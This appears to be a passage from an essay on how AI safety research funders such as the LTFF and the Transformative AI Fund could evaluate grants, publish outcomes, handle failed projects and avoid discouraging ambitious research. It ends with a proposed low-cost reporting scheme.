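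In 2023, an outside evaluation, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, concluded that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It recommended the fund to donors but asked for faster responses and better records of the reasons for grants. The research took an average of about ten working days for each organisation, including planning and correspondence. None of the main findings about the LTFF concerned what earlier grantees had produced, so the evaluation checked the selection process and didn't replace work like Sempere's.

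The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, has promised more, committing in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* to quarterly public reports that include an assessment of impact. The first is due before the end of 2026, and the fund asks people to judge it by these reports. Grants that need privacy will stay out of the public database but count towards the totals, which is a good way to keep some record of them public. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* also tells donors that the fund's full-time team tracks applicants' outcomes.

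A fund that opened in August can't say much by December about the value of the research it has paid for. Its first report could still give response times and explain what the fund hoped each grant would achieve, which would make later reports more useful. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there is a record to review. Most research from the first grants will probably still be unfinished then.

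### Whether to name the failures

Sempere also wrote a grant-by-grant version of his evaluation, which he showed to some LTFF managers but decided not to publish. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that a public verdict could embarrass those who had failed or lead others to treat them badly. Many of his judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could seriously harm the grantee. He published only two examples, one about Miles, who was already a public figure, and one with the Moscow organiser's permission.

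The argument for publishing evaluations of named grantees is that donors and other funders can learn very little from totals alone. A reader complained that a success rate means little when nobody can see what Sempere counted as failure. Another funder might learn from a published evaluation that a method didn't work, or that a grantee never started the project. Researchers who did well would also get some credit. At least one 2019 grantee said Sempere could publish his evaluation.

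Funders don't fully protect grantees by staying silent, either. EA Funds once approved $100,000 for a video game meant to explain why an AI system might be hard to switch off. Nearly two years later, a critic who had been browsing the public grants database wrote about the project on a forum. When funders publish no evaluations, people with much less information will write their own, and grantees may see those evaluations only when everyone else does.

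Funders readily publicize successful grants. Coefficient Giving profiles four people who received its career grants, all of whom went on to do relevant work. One left a software job at Microsoft, used the grant for a master's degree and now tests AI models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The profiles show that such grants can go very well, but readers can't tell how many others produced nothing useful.

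The best compromise is to publish totals that cover every grant and to name individuals only if they agree. Grantees who did well are more likely to agree, so the totals must include those who refuse. Some grantees opt out of publicity altogether. The 52 recipients who asked the LTFF to publish nothing account for about one in six of the 327 grants in the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues.

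Funders could share the named verdicts with each other in confidence, but a researcher might then be turned down for years because of a mistake in a document they have never seen. Researchers should be able to read the verdict and add a reply before funders share it. The LTFF did something similar with its public write-ups, which it showed to grantees before publication, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021).

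### Does accountability discourage ambition?

Suppose a researcher needs a new grant every year and can choose between two projects. The safe one has an 80% chance of producing a visible result worth 1 unit. The ambitious one has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 10. On average the ambitious project is worth 2 units and the safe one 0.8, so a funder should prefer the ambitious one. But if the funder renews only people with a visible result, choosing the ambitious project cuts the researcher's chance of being paid next year from 80% to 20%, and most people who depend on that income would choose the safe one.

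Braun thanked people for resisting this kind of pressure, except where their work was likely to do active harm. In a later comment, he explained that funders struggle to evaluate ambitious proposals because these typically lack good short-term milestones. He didn't claim that grantmakers could easily fix this. One reader appreciated the kind words but pointed out that people still have to pay rent.

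Buck Shlegeris agreed that jobs push people away from ambitious work, because AI companies need help with their current problems, but he doubted that funding does the same. He wished Braun had limited his thanks to research that seemed worth trying at the time. By that standard, Shlegeris was glad the Alignment Research Center had done its work. He wished interpretability researchers had either been more practical earlier or made more careful claims about their progress towards ambitious goals.

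Neither of the two wants to punish a researcher just because a risky project failed, but they disagree about which projects were good bets and how much praise someone deserves for making a bad one. A funder who wants to follow Shlegeris's standard needs to know what the researcher was trying to do, why it seemed promising and what they claimed along the way. Keeping a record of this would discourage ambition far less than demanding a result every year, and it would make it easier to defend a researcher whose good idea didn't work.

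There is some evidence that ambitious work can get funded. In a reply to Braun, a grantmaker at Coefficient said the organization had made about $40 million in grants over the past year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger guarantees of safety. The grantmaker didn't think this settled whether funders' incentives discourage ambitious work. The total also doesn't show how much went to people working alone, or what a grantee must achieve to be funded again.

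Judging failed projects fairly will still be difficult. Another commenter guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals, and that these people often have strong opinions and favourite directions. An evaluator who thought a theory was hopeless from the start might treat its failure as proof. One evaluator should therefore judge whether the researcher carried out the plan competently, and someone more sympathetic to the approach should help judge whether it was worth trying.

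### A workable minimum

Funders could ask for four things without turning a small grant into a large administrative job:

- A dated statement of aims. Before starting, the researcher writes half a page on what they will try, what would count as success and what would make them stop. They can change the plan if they add a dated note explaining why.
- An output. This could be a paper, a forum post, code or working notes. If the result is too dangerous to publish, one informed reader confirms in confidence that it exists and is what the researcher claims.
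- A short account of what failed. A page is enough to explain which approaches didn't work and why. The funder receives it, and the researcher decides whether to publish it.
- An outside evaluation of a random sample of grants, including private ones. The evaluator publishes the totals and shows each grantee the verdict on their work.

Letting grantees change their plans is important. Coefficient Giving describes a grantee, Bryce Cai, who had planned to spend his grant on introductory AI safety projects but was offered an internship at a biosecurity organisation. He took it with Coefficient's support, and it led to a full-time job. An evaluator who held him to the original plan would have counted the grant as a failure.

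Researchers will naturally describe their own work generously. One forum user suggested emailing each grantee a form showing what they wrote in their application and asking them how well they achieved it, with random checks to keep people honest. This would be very cheap, and the checks could be part of the outside evaluation. The grants to check must be chosen at random because managers tend to remember the unusually good and bad ones.

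The cost would be small for a fund the size of the LTFF, which averaged about 90 grants a year of roughly $43,000 each. If each grantee spent four hours on the paperwork, and an outsider spent ten hours on each of 20 grants, the total would be 560 hours. At $50 an hour that is $28,000, or about 0.7% of the money granted.

A sample of 20 gives only a rough answer. If ten of the 20 grants succeeded, the true success rate among all 90 would probably be between about 30% and 70%. The sample could also miss the grants that matter most. If only two of the 90 were great successes, the sample would have a 60% chance of including neither. The fund should therefore also list what it considers its biggest successes and let the evaluator check those separately.

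A funder can enforce these requirements without penalising negative results by refusing to consider a new application until the researcher has sent in the output and an account of what failed. Someone who spent a year on a theory that turned out to be wrong could apply again the next day with a page explaining the mistake. A researcher who took the money and did nothing would have to admit it or invent a year's work that an evaluator might ask to see.
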